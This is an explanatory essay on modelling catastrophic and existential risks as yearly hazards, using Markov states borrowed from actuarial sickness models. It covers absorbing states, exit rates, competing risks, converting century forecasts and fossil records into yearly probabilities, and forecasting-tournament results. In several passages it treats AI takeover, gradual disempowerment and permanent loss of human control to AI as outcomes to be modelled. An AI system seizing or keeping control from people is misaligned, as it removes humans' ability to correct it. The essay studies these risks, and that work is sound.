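# Modelling catastrophic risks as yearly hazards: fatal outcomes, partial damage and recovery

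## What a yearly hazard model is

A yearly hazard model estimates how likely civilisation is to survive a given number of years. For each year, the modeller assigns a probability to each kind of catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. A computer then steps through the years one at a time, drawing random numbers to decide whether each catastrophe happens, how bad it is and whether the world recovers. If the computer simulates the same century ten thousand times, the fraction of runs in which civilisation still exists at the end is an estimate of its chance of surviving the century. The simplest versions can be worked out without a computer, using a one-line formula.

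Researchers use these models because there are no past human extinctions to count. They have to get their numbers from other sources, and to build a model they at least have to write those numbers down. Many of the methods come from insurance.

### A patient with three conditions

Actuaries have a standard model of a policyholder who is healthy, sick or dead. A healthy person can fall sick or die, a sick person can recover or die, and death is permanent. *Transition Intensities for a Model for Permanent Health Insurance* (Cordeiro, 2002) builds on the version that a British actuarial body published in 1991. That body estimated one number for each of the four moves from the records of insured men in 1975–78. Permanent health insurance pays an income while the holder is too ill to work, so its cost depends on how often people fall ill and how long they stay ill. Insurers can calculate premiums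 and reserves from the four numbers, as Ling explains in a thesis on the same model.

Each condition in a yearly hazard model is a *state*. The *exit rate* of a state is the yearly probability of leaving it. With a constant exit rate of 10%, the average stay is ten years. An *absorbing state* has an exit rate of zero, so anything that enters it never leaves.

Now put civilisation in the patient's place:

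| Move | For the patient | For civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy to sick | Falls ill | A non-fatal catastrophe, which does harm but leaves a path to recovery |
| Sick to healthy | Recovers | Rebuilding |
| Healthy to dead | Dies suddenly | A catastrophe that ends things outright |
| Sick to dead | Dies of the illness, or of something else while weak | A further blow, or a failure to recover |

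"Sick" becomes the *damaged state*, the period after a non-fatal catastrophe in which recovery is incomplete and other hazards may be higher. "Dead" is harder to define, because a civilisation can be lost in more ways than a patient can. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists biological extinction, permanent loss of the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and permanent loss of meaningful human agency. All three would be absorbing states if they really are permanent, but their permanence needs some argument.

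A yearly hazard model with no absorbing state cannot represent extinction. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten imagined futures in yearly steps for a thousand years. Each year the program drew a random number between 0 and 1, and civilisation collapsed if the number was below the scenario's hazard, which was between zero and 0.5%. After a collapse, civilisation kept a fraction of its technology, lay dormant for some decades and started again. The paper describes the hazard as "existential", but civilisation always recovers, although it can lose centuries to disaster. This design suits a study of how often a civilisation would be active enough for distant astronomers to notice, but not an estimate of extinction risk. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters for collapse and recovery are assumptions rather than observations.

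### From yearly hazards to survival

The *yearly hazard* is the probability that an event happens this year, given that no absorbing outcome has happened before. For example, a 70-year-old's chance of dying this year is a hazard. A newborn's chance of dying at exactly 70 is smaller, because the newborn must first survive to 70.

The *survival probability*, S(n), is the probability that no absorbing outcome has happened by the end of year n. To survive n years, civilisation has to survive each of them in turn, so the yearly chances of survival multiply:

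S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

Here h₁ is the total hazard of absorbing outcomes in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on. If the hazard is the same every year, the formula becomes S(n) = (1 − h)ⁿ.

If the hazard is 0.2% a year (an invented figure), the chance of surviving one year is 99.8%, and the chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 81.9%. The chance of disaster within the hundred years is therefore about 18.1%. Adding up the yearly hazards would give 20%, which is too high because a world that ended in year 30 cannot end again in year 60. The hazard in year 100 is still 0.2%, but the probability that the world ends in exactly that year is 0.998⁹⁹ × 0.2%, or about 0.16%, because the world must first survive 99 years.

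Non-fatal catastrophes affect the formula only through h. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fatal hazard is 0.1% in a normal world and 1.1% in a damaged one, and that a tenth of the simulated worlds that survive to the start of a given year are damaged. The hazard for that year is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1.1% = 0.2%. The damaged worlds contribute 0.11 of those 0.2 percentage points, just over half.

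When there are several hazards, only the first fatal one can happen. Statisticians call these *competing risks*. *Optimal designs for discrete-time survival models with competing risks* defines each hazard as the probability that its cause strikes in a period, given that nothing has struck before, so the total hazard is the sum of the individual hazards. But people tend to estimate each risk as if the others did not exist. Two independent hazards of 0.1% estimated that way combine to 1 − 0.999², or 0.1999%, which for a single year is negligibly less than their sum of 0.2%.

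Competition between risks can have a visible effect over a century. Ismam, who has a background in insurance, published a model with competing risks on the Effective Altruism Forum, using the estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts existential catastrophe from nuclear war and from climate change at 1 in 1,000 each over a hundred years. In the model, nuclear war falls to 0.95 in 1,000 and climate change to 0.88 in 1,000. Climate change falls further because Ismam assumed that its hazard doubles every ten years, so most of it comes late in the century, when another catastrophe is more likely to have happened first.

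Catastrophes can happen at any time of year, so much of the literature uses continuous time. The hazard is then a rate, μ(t), and the probability of surviving to time t is S(t) = exp(−cumulative hazard), where the cumulative hazard is the integral of μ from 0 to t. A constant yearly rate r gives a yearly probability of 1 − exp(−r). For r = 0.002 that is 0.1998%, so treating the rate as the probability barely changes the calculated survival over a century, which falls from 81.87% to 81.86%. For r = 0.1, the same mistake lowers the calculated survival over ten years from 36.8% to 34.9%.

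A yearly model is good enough when the probability of any change of state within a year is small and the hazards don't change much during the year. It becomes less reliable when two important events can happen in the same year and their order matters, as when a war leads to an engineered pandemic. The modeller then needs shorter steps or an explicit rule for what happens within the year.

### What the model forgets

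Most of these models rest on the *Markov assumption* that the odds of each next step depend only on the present state, not on how the world reached it. A civilisation that has been damaged for one year therefore faces the same odds as one that has been damaged for eighty. The odds can still change over time. For example, a hazard can rise every year until 2060, as long as it is the same in any given year for every world in the same state.

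The assumption is plainly false for patients. In Cordeiro's tables of British men's claims in 1979–82, 5,423 claims ended in recovery and 73 in death under policies that start paying after one week of illness. Under policies that start paying after 26 weeks, the figures were 164 and 59. Death therefore ended about one claim in 75 in the first group and more than one in four in the second. Some of this difference comes from the mix of diseases rather than from time spent ill, because a man with a chest infection is usually back at work long before week 26, and those still ill by then have worse diseases. Similarly, a world still in ruins fifty years after a war probably had a worse war than one that had recovered by then.

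Modellers can give a Markov model memory by adding states. If the kind of illness matters, they can split "sick" by cause, as Cordeiro did with 18 categories. If time itself matters, they can split it by duration. *Markov modeling in R* (Kouame, Kouakou and colleagues, 2026) does this for breast cancer. It replaces a single remission state with ten, one for each year in remission, and gives each its own probability of death, from 5% in the first year to 14% in the seventh. These are called *tunnel states*, because a patient spends one step in each and then moves to the next or leaves the tunnel. The model is still formally Markov, because the current state now records how long the patient has been in remission, but it has thirteen states instead of four.

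It is disputed whether catastrophic risks need this treatment. Ismam could think of no existential risk with a substantial memory effect, except perhaps that a long period of severe warming would be worse than a short one. A commenter on the post suggested adding states for an ongoing great-power war or an ongoing pandemic, since either could change the other risks. The commenter has the stronger case, at least for a model that includes damage and recovery, because there we would want to know how long the world has been damaged and what damaged it. But every addition increases the number of hazards to estimate. Tracking three yes-or-no facts about the past turns one state into eight, and each of the eight needs hazards that nobody has measured.

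### Where the method came from, and why people use it here

These methods are well established. The chain of states is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov (1856–1922), and *Modelling epidemiological and economics processes* dates its first uses in health care to the second half of the twentieth century. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' 2027 exam syllabus for British actuaries, *Risk Modelling and Survival Analysis (CS2)* (2026), covers sickness models, including ones that depend on how long a person has been ill. The wider field is survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for something to happen.

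Biologists have applied the same mathematics to species. The fossil record suggests that a constant risk of extinction is a fair approximation for many groups of organisms. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this to set an upper limit on natural risks to humanity. If the yearly probability of natural extinction were as high as 1 in 14,000, *Homo sapiens* would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving the 200,000 years it has existed, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. The result is strong given how little data it uses, but it does not apply to nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which our ancestors never faced.

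For those newer dangers, the numbers come mostly from judgement. One reason to use a formal model anyway is that it lets us compare different risks. An asteroid and an AI system have little in common, but we can estimate a yearly hazard for each and see which is larger and when.

Another reason is that the model makes assumptions explicit, so readers can check and dispute them. Ismam argues that any estimate of long-run risk depends on an assumption, usually unstated, about how the risk changes over time. Ismam's post gives an average wait of 194 years until an existential catastrophe, with AI as the largest risk at 10% over the century. The post's table lists a doubling time of five years for the AI hazard, but the coefficient printed beside it and the 194-year result both fit a doubling time of ten years. Recalculating with five years and keeping everything else the same, including the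 10% and Ismam's choice to freeze the AI hazard after year 100, shortens the average wait by nearly half a century, to about 148 years.

The third use is to put a value on prevention. The Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) takes the usual economic sum of future welfare and multiplies welfare at each moment by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 permanently after extinction. A recession or a war lowers welfare for a while, whereas extinction eliminates all later welfare. Putting numbers on this requires survival probabilities. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates that halving all non-natural extinction risk from 2026 to 2125 would add between 35 and 49 years to humanity's expected survival, for yearly risks between roughly 0.07% and 1.5%. This estimate assumes that the risk returns to its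 old level in 2126 and stays there. If the risk instead faded by itself after this century, surviving the century would be worth far more.

### Six hazards of different kinds

A single number per year suits some dangers better than others. *Nuclear war* can break out in any year in which rival states have nuclear weapons, and a war that leaves survivors can be followed by another. *Natural pandemics*, from pathogens that evolved without human design, have recurred throughout history. *Engineered pandemics* come from pathogens that somebody built or altered, so their hazard changes with the available tools and the number of people who can use them. All three are recurrent shocks, and the modeller needs a frequency and a range of severities for each.

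*AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control from humans and keep it, is closer to a one-time transition. Much of the danger may lie in the move to systems capable of it, however many years that takes. *Totalitarian lock-in* is a dictatorship with such a firm hold on the world that it lasts for centuries or forever, so the rate at which such regimes end matters as much as the chance that one begins. *Gradual disempowerment* is a slow drift in which people hand over economic and political decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. There may never be a single year in which this catastrophe happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accounts for this with a separate probability term for permanent losses that occur without any civilisation-scale catastrophe. A yearly model can include such a drift only if it tracks something that builds up from one year to the next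 and the modeller specifies the level at which it becomes irreversible.

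## Choosing the states and deciding which have no exit

The first step in building a model is to list the states the world can be in and decide which of them it can leave. This choice can affect the results more than any of the hazards. If a worldwide dictatorship is an absorbing state, meaning one with no exit, every simulated world that enters it is lost. With an exit rate of 2% a year (an invented figure), the dictatorship would instead last fifty years on average.

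There are five main candidates for a state with no exit, four of them bad and one good:

| State | What the world is like | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans are left | Another intelligent species evolves |
| Unrecoverable collapse | People survive but cannot rebuild an advanced civilisation | Slow rebuilding after all, or extinction |
| Permanent loss of human control to AI | AI systems make the decisions that matter, and people cannot take them back | The systems fail or fight each other, or humans die out |
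| Permanent totalitarian rule | One regime controls the whole world | Revolt, a split among the rulers, or extinction |
| Existential security | The risk of existential catastrophe is close to zero and stays there | A danger that nobody foresaw |

### Permanence rather than deaths

The list follows from how philosophers define existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom (2013) defines an existential risk in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He distinguishes three kinds, which lock in a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible form. His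 definition doesn't mention permanence, but Greaves (2023) notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that Ord's discussion makes clear he intends it.

Neither definition depends on the number of deaths. A nuclear war that killed 99% of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt. But if a regime took over the world without killing anyone, lasted forever and left people with little worth having, that would be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's original 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, made the same distinction between "endurable" harms, which people can recover from or cope with, and "terminal" ones. Its examples of a terminal outcome for a single person include a lifetime prison sentence as well as death.

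Bostrom's 2013 classification is broader than Ord's. Besides extinction, it includes *permanent stagnation*, in which humanity survives but never gets close to the most advanced technology feasible. In a *flawed realization*, humanity reaches that level, but in a way that irreversibly wastes most of the possible value. In *subsequent ruination*, things start well at that level but later go permanently wrong. Bostrom points out that extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, whereas the other two depend on a value judgement. A simulation can easily check whether anyone is alive in 2126, but it can check whether the future is "flawed" only if the modeller has first defined what counts.

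### The exit-rate test

To decide whether a state is absorbing, a modeller can ask what could end it, how likely that is each year, and how many years the model covers. If the yearly exit rate is r, the chance that the world is still in the state after n years is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is the survival formula with the exit rate in place of the hazard.

| Yearly exit rate | Still there after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 1 million years |
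|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 36.8% |

A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. To have at least even odds of lasting a million years, it needs a yearly exit rate below about 7 in 10 million. Treating a state as absorbing, meaning that it has no exit, is therefore an approximation whose accuracy depends on the time horizon. If the yearly exit rate is 1 in 10,000, this approximation overstates the state's chance of lasting by about one percentage point over a century and by nearly 100 percentage points over a million years.

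A yearly chance of escape is easily confused with a total one. Greaves describes a "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", which will probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of ever being overthrown. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, that 1% corresponds to an exit rate of about 1 in 100 million a year, a million times lower than the 1% in the table's first row. Greaves uses the example against one reading of Ord's definition, in which "potential" means the best future that is still possible. On that reading the dictatorship has destroyed no potential, because a good future remains possible. Greaves thinks it should still count as an existential catastrophe, and prefers to define one as an event that removes a large fraction of the future's *expected value*, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. A model can be used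 with either definition if it records both how many worlds enter the dictatorship and how many are still in it at the end.

It also matters where an exit leads, because only exits towards recovery count when deciding whether humanity has lost its future. Suppose a dictatorship has a 0.1% yearly chance of giving way to a free society and a 0.1% yearly chance of ending in extinction (both figures are invented). After a thousand years, only 13.5% of the worlds that entered the dictatorship are still in it, and half of the rest are extinct. More than half of the worlds have therefore not recovered, even though the dictatorship is not an absorbing state.

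The exit rate is usually a guess, and using the average of the possible rates gives the wrong chance that a regime will last. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a regime's exit rate is 1% a year and a 10% chance that it is zero (these figures are also invented). The average rate is 0.9%, which implies a 0.012% chance of lasting a thousand years. The correct chance is just over 10%, because the regime always lasts if the rate is zero and almost never does if it is 1%. A modeller should therefore draw the exit rate once for each simulated world and keep it fixed, rather than use the average in all of them.

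Another of Greaves's examples shows how such uncertainty could arise. In "Secret lock-in", a world dictatorship has AI technology that makes it permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else still reasonably hopes that the resistance will win. An exit rate based on their expectations, or on how earlier dictatorships ended, would be far too high.

### What a description of the world leaves open

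The October 2026 paper *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the condition of the world with three separate quantities. *Biological survival* is whether humans are alive, and *civilisational capacity* is what they can organise and produce. *Human agency* is their practical ability to shape important decisions, challenge them and change them later.

If survival, capacity and agency are each either intact or lost (a simplification that the paper does not make), there are five possible combinations. Extinction removes all three. If humans survive, they can have both capacity and agency, as in a normal world, or lack one or both. AI takeover and gradual disempowerment would produce a rich civilisation that people no longer direct, which has capacity without agency. A human dictatorship is harder to classify, because a few people still direct everything. The paper does not specify how influence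 has to be spread among people for agency to be intact, so a model that includes totalitarian rule needs its own criterion.

None of the five combinations shows whether a loss is permanent. The paper argues that no description of a state can do so alone, because the same losses may be temporary in one setting and irreversible in another. Two wars might kill the same number of people and destroy the same amount of industry, but leave very different chances of recovery if only one leaves survivors with the knowledge and organisation to rebuild. Bostrom also asks for evidence about recovery. He expects that people would usually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who proposes a permanent one has to explain why they would not. He suggests three possible reasons: the collapse destroys some critical resource for good, the human gene pool degenerates irreversibly, or tiny groups learn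 how to bring down any civilisation and nobody can erase the knowledge.

For the same reason, the paper warns against inferring permanence from a failure to recover by some date. If a simulation stops in 2126 with 4% of its worlds in ruins, the result is a 4% chance of being in ruins in 2126, not a 4% chance of unrecoverable collapse. This is right, but a long wait without recovery is still evidence of permanence. If the regime with a 10% chance of having no exit and a 90% chance of a 1% yearly exit rate is still in power after a century, the chance that it has no exit rises to 23%. After five centuries, it is 94%.

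The three kinds of loss can also overlap, so the chance of avoiding all three is not simply the product of the chances of avoiding each. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe leaves a 90% chance of avoiding each one. If the losses were independent, the chance of avoiding all three would be 0.9³, or about 73%. If they always occurred together, it would be 90%. A simulation avoids this by putting each world in exactly one state at a time, but then the modeller has to decide, for example, whether an AI takeover that kills everyone counts as takeover or as extinction.

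### Could another species replace us?

Even extinction, which seems the clearest case of a state with no exit, might have one if "humanity" is defined widely. Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, rather than as *Homo sapiens*. Ord uses the word in a similarly wide sense, and Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him explaining that he does not mean to exclude successors to our species. If another intelligent species evolved after we were gone, it might be able to do what we failed to do.

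Vasco Grilo, who has published several estimates of extinction risk, thinks another intelligent species would very likely evolve if humans went extinct. Humans appeared 66 million years after the last mass extinction. Grilo assumes that after a repeat of that event, another intelligent species would take twice as long on average, 132 million years, with the same chance of appearing each year. He also assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years. The chance that no such species appears in that time is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%.

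The developer of a calculator for civilisation's long-run prospects disagreed with Grilo on several points. The climate may become too hostile for intelligent life within 100 to 500 million years. With Grilo's average of 132 million years for a successor to evolve, that raises the chance of no successor from 0.05% to between 2% and 47%. Human intelligence may have been an evolutionary accident, produced by something like sexual selection and unlikely to recur. A new species might find that we had used up the fissile material and scattered the phosphorus, and it could go extinct too. It might also have worse values than ours, although Grilo sees no reason to expect that.

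The 0.05% estimate is much too confident. It extrapolates from a single case that we were bound to observe, since nobody would be here to do the calculation if intelligence had not evolved. Bostrom calls a replacement "very far from certain" and adds that it would be less likely if the catastrophe also killed the great apes. He defines early human extinction as an existential catastrophe regardless of what comes later, so his definition doesn't answer the biological question.

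For most models the disagreement makes no difference. An average wait of 132 million years means an exit rate of less than 1 in 100 million a year, so even on Grilo's assumptions the chance of a replacement within a thousand years is below 1 in 100,000. Extinction can therefore be treated as absorbing in any model that covers centuries or millennia. Over hundreds of millions of years it may not be absorbing, and a modeller working on that scale would do better to estimate the chance of a successor species separately from the chance of human recovery.

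### Are stagnation and dystopia end states?

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* proposes a way to simulate repeated collapses and recoveries in which the only final outcomes are extinction and an interstellar civilisation, with self-sustaining colonies around at least two stars. Stagnation and dystopia are paths to extinction in this model rather than separate states. A civilisation on either path never becomes interstellar, and something else eventually kills everyone, at the latest when the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable.

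There is a good case for this over a long enough horizon. Bostrom lists permanent stagnation as a class of existential catastrophe, but he also argues that the longer a civilisation stays at a middling level of technology, the more likely it is to advance beyond that level or collapse. His "recurrent collapse", an endless cycle of ruin and rebuilding, would need a cause that is always strong enough to destroy civilisation but never strong enough to kill off humanity, and that no later civilisation learns to avoid. He concedes in a footnote that even this cycle would eventually end in extinction.

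However, a totalitarian regime might settle other star systems, and the model would count that as a success. The post accepts in a footnote that a fuller model would split the interstellar outcome into one with enormous value and another with enormous disvalue. It also says that long-lasting global totalitarian governments could make the picture very different, since the model only includes them by averaging them into its other probabilities. In a model that covers a few centuries, it is better to keep dystopia and stagnation as separate states with low exit rates, because a world can easily spend the whole simulation in one of them. A model that runs until the Sun destroys Earth can drop stagnation, but still needs a state for a bad civilisation that has spread beyond Earth.

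### Why a model needs a horizon or a safe state

If every absorbing state is a bad one and the yearly hazard stays above some fixed positive level, the model always ends in catastrophe. With the invented hazard of 0.2% a year, the chance of survival is 81.9% after a century, 13.5% after a thousand years and about 2 in a billion after ten thousand. A lower hazard only delays catastrophe, and including damage and recovery doesn't prevent it as long as every state keeps some path to it. This certainty comes from the model's structure and is not evidence about the world.

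One remedy is to model a fixed period, such as a century, and estimate only the chance of surviving it. The other is to add a good absorbing state, which Ord calls *existential security*, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". As *What is existential security* explains, the yearly risk can be above zero, but it must keep falling or be extremely low and roughly stable. Even a very low stable risk makes catastrophe practically certain eventually, so existential security is also absorbing only over a limited time horizon. A secure world with a fatal hazard of 1 in a million a year has a 37% chance of surviving a million years.

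A falling hazard leaves a chance of surviving forever only if it falls fast enough. If the hazard starts at 0.2% a year and halves every century, that chance is about 75%. If it is 0.2% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the yearly hazards add up without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain, although the chance of surviving the first million years is still 97%.

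Whether a safe state exists is an open question. Bostrom thinks that risk might be very low once a civilisation has reached the limits of technology in good condition. It would have colonies that no disaster on a single planet could destroy, few dangerous inventions left to discover, and superintelligent advice. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* adds that any technology able to destroy an interstellar civilisation would probably have destroyed it during the centuries it took to spread between stars. It also argues, on pragmatic grounds, that if the universe contains dangers no civilisation can escape, the long-run future has little value in any case, so planners can concentrate on the possibility that there are no such dangers. That may be a reasonable way to choose priorities, but it gives no reason to raise an estimate of the chance of survival. Colonies are also weak protection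 against a hostile AI, which could travel between them.

A commenter on the same post described a very simple model with a good and a bad ending. Humanity starts in a "lake". Business as usual will probably keep it there, but could sweep it into a "trench" that it can never leave. Deliberate action leads through a hard period, the "valley of tears", to a permanent "shelter". If we leave out the valley and assume a fixed yearly chance s of reaching the shelter and h of falling into the trench, the chance of ending up in the shelter is s/(s + h). With invented values of 0.2% for h and 0.5% for s, that chance is 71%. If s is only 0.1%, it is 33%. The shelter makes much less difference over a single century, when an s of 0.5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 18.1% to 14.4%.

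## Turning forecasts and historical records into yearly probabilities

Evidence about catastrophic risks rarely comes as a yearly hazard. Forecasters usually give a probability for a whole century, and fossils show only how long our species has lasted. Converting either into a yearly figure takes simple arithmetic, but it also requires an assumption about how the risk varies over time.

### A forecast for a whole period

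Suppose a forecaster gives a probability P that a catastrophe happens within n years. If the hazard h is the same every year, the chance of getting through all n years is (1 − h)ⁿ, which has to equal 1 − P. Solving for h gives

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over a hundred years at one in six. The formula converts this to 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.182% a year. Dividing one in six by a hundred gives 0.167% a year, which compounds to 15.4% over the century instead of 16.7%.

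| Ord's estimate | Over 100 years | Yearly hazard, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | 0.105% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| All existential risks | 1 in 6 | 0.182% |

The first four rows add up to less than the total because the table leaves out some of Ord's categories. All the numbers are his personal judgements, and the third decimal place only keeps the arithmetic consistent.

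A yearly hazard lets us compare forecasts with different end dates. Ord's century runs from 2021 to 2120, while many other forecasts stop at 2100. At 0.182% a year, his one-in-six risk becomes 13.6% by 2100. The forecasts must also cover the same outcomes. Ord's figure includes permanent dictatorship and unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, so it should be higher than an extinction-only forecast based on the same views.

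The modeller adds the assumption of a constant rate to Ord's estimate. One in six is also compatible with a century in which nearly all the danger falls in a single decade. The assumption doesn't affect the modelled chance of surviving that century, but it greatly affects the chance of surviving the first twenty years, or the next three hundred.

Where a record contains some events, the modeller can estimate the yearly hazard by dividing the number of events by the number of years, and then convert it into a probability over a longer period. Bridget Williams describes forecasters doing this for epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The rate they mentioned most often was 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance of such an epidemic by 2100. The forecasters disagreed about which centuries and which epidemics to count.

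### A record with no events

There are no past human extinctions to count, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used how long humans have survived to set an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, eruptions and diseases. If the yearly rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). The chance of surviving 200,000 years would be 82% at a rate of 1 in a million a year, and 10% at 1 in 87,000. It falls to about one in a million only at the rate of 1 in 14,000 mentioned earlier.

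Statisticians call this chance the *likelihood* of the rate. To get an upper bound, the modeller chooses the lowest likelihood worth taking seriously and solves for the rate:

μ = ln(1/likelihood) / t

| Starting point of the record | Length | Bound at a likelihood of 10% | Bound at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
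| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Even the highest of these rates amounts to 0.7% a century, far below Ord's total of 16.7%. The longer records give tighter bounds, but these apply to us only if our risks resemble those of earlier humans who were less like us.

The probability that the true rate is above the bound of 1 in 87,000 depends on what the modeller believed beforehand, so it can differ from the 10% likelihood. It is 10% if every rate seemed equally plausible, but only about 0.6% if every order of magnitude between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 seemed equally plausible.

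Other evidence is consistent with the bounds. Fossil estimates of the mammal extinction rate go up to about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and human-like species typically lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about once every 6 million years. Super-eruptions come closest to conflicting with the bounds, since one estimate is that they happen every 17,000 years. But the largest eruption of the past 2 million years happened 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it, so most super-eruptions are probably survivable.

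A model that used the upper bound of 1 in 14,000 as its best estimate of the natural hazard would almost certainly overstate the risk. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses an engineering rule for systems that have never failed, which estimates the yearly probability of failure as 1/(3n) after n years without one. For 200,000 years, this gives about 1 in 600,000.

The rule is misleading when the record is short. Baum applies it to the 77 years from the first nuclear weapon to 2022 and gets about 0.4% a year, or 35% over a century. This result depends only on the length of the record, so we would get the same answer for anything else invented in 1945, whether or not it was dangerous.

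### What the long record leaves out

Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thinks that 200,000 years of human survival are weak evidence about natural risks today. Disaster analysts usually separate the *hazard* (here the physical event, not a yearly probability) from *exposure* (who is in its path) and *vulnerability* (how much it harms them). Asteroids probably arrive about as often as they ever did, but they would now hit a civilisation that depends on worldwide infrastructure and trade, which no earlier humans had. Baum also argues that a collapse of civilisation could matter nearly as much as extinction, and that for most of human history there was no civilisation that could collapse.

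If we assume for illustration that modern global civilisation is 250 years old, the likelihood formula gives a weaker bound. Civilisation's survival so far rules out, at the 10% level, only a yearly probability of collapse from natural causes above about 1 in 109.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly accept this. They limit their bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and they note that air travel could spread a disease further and that a government could mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. But they point out that the bound still constrains claims of a higher risk today. Anyone who puts the yearly probability of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14.

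In a yearly model, the bound is good evidence about the probability of moving straight from a normal world to extinction by natural causes, but it is almost no evidence about the probability of moving to the damaged state, where Baum's objection applies in full.

The historical record is also a biased sample, because any species that studies its own history must have survived so far, whatever the true extinction rate. This *observer selection effect* could make the risk of extinction look lower than it is.

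Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how large the effect could be. In their simplest model, a species becomes capable of science through one chance step that is equally likely every year. Even if that step takes billions of years on average, the strict bound only moves from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the looser one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. To see why, suppose that extinction happens once in 1,000 years on average and science takes a million years to develop. The few species that reach science before dying out will mostly have done so within a thousand years or so, so their scientists would find a much shorter record than ours.

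The correction fails if science always takes a fixed, very long time to develop. If no species could develop it in under 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of our record would be informative, and the looser bound would weaken to about 1 in 2,200 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed delay implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia, which suggests that the rest of the development toward science could have been faster too. If the minimum were 100,000 years, the bounds would only double.

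This selection effect is serious only for catastrophes that leave nobody to record them. Epidemics and wars with survivors appear in historical records, so a modeller can count them much as usual. *Universal Doomsday*, by Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), makes a different selection argument, based on our early position in history rather than our survival. The strength of that argument depends heavily on prior assumptions about how many civilisations last.

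### Asking forecasters

For the newer risks, the probabilities have to come from people's judgment. Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works badly for existential risk because feedback comes too slowly and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to get round this. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. According to Williams, 89 were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate short-run predictions, and 80 were experts. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and later tried to persuade members of the other group. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2024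 and 2030. For questions with longer horizons, they tried bonuses for people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted other participants' forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

The main questions used two levels of severity. A *catastrophe* kills at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. *Extinction* means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for 2100, to which the table adds constant yearly hazards over 78 years:

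| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% (0.29% a year) | 9% (0.12% a year) |
| Extinction | 6% (0.079% a year) | 1% (0.013% a year) |

These outcomes don't match the states of a yearly model. "Catastrophe" includes extinction, so a modeller who wants the non-fatal hazard has to subtract the probability of extinction from the probability of catastrophe. A collapse with a million survivors who never rebuild counts in the tournament as a catastrophe but not as extinction, although in a yearly model it is a state with no exit. A permanent dictatorship that takes power without bloodshed counts as neither a catastrophe nor extinction.

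Experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of about two for catastrophe and six for extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests, roughly, that experts expect about 30% of catastrophes to end in extinction and superforecasters about 11%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad a catastrophe would get. The gap in percentage points was widest on AI and narrowest on nuclear war.

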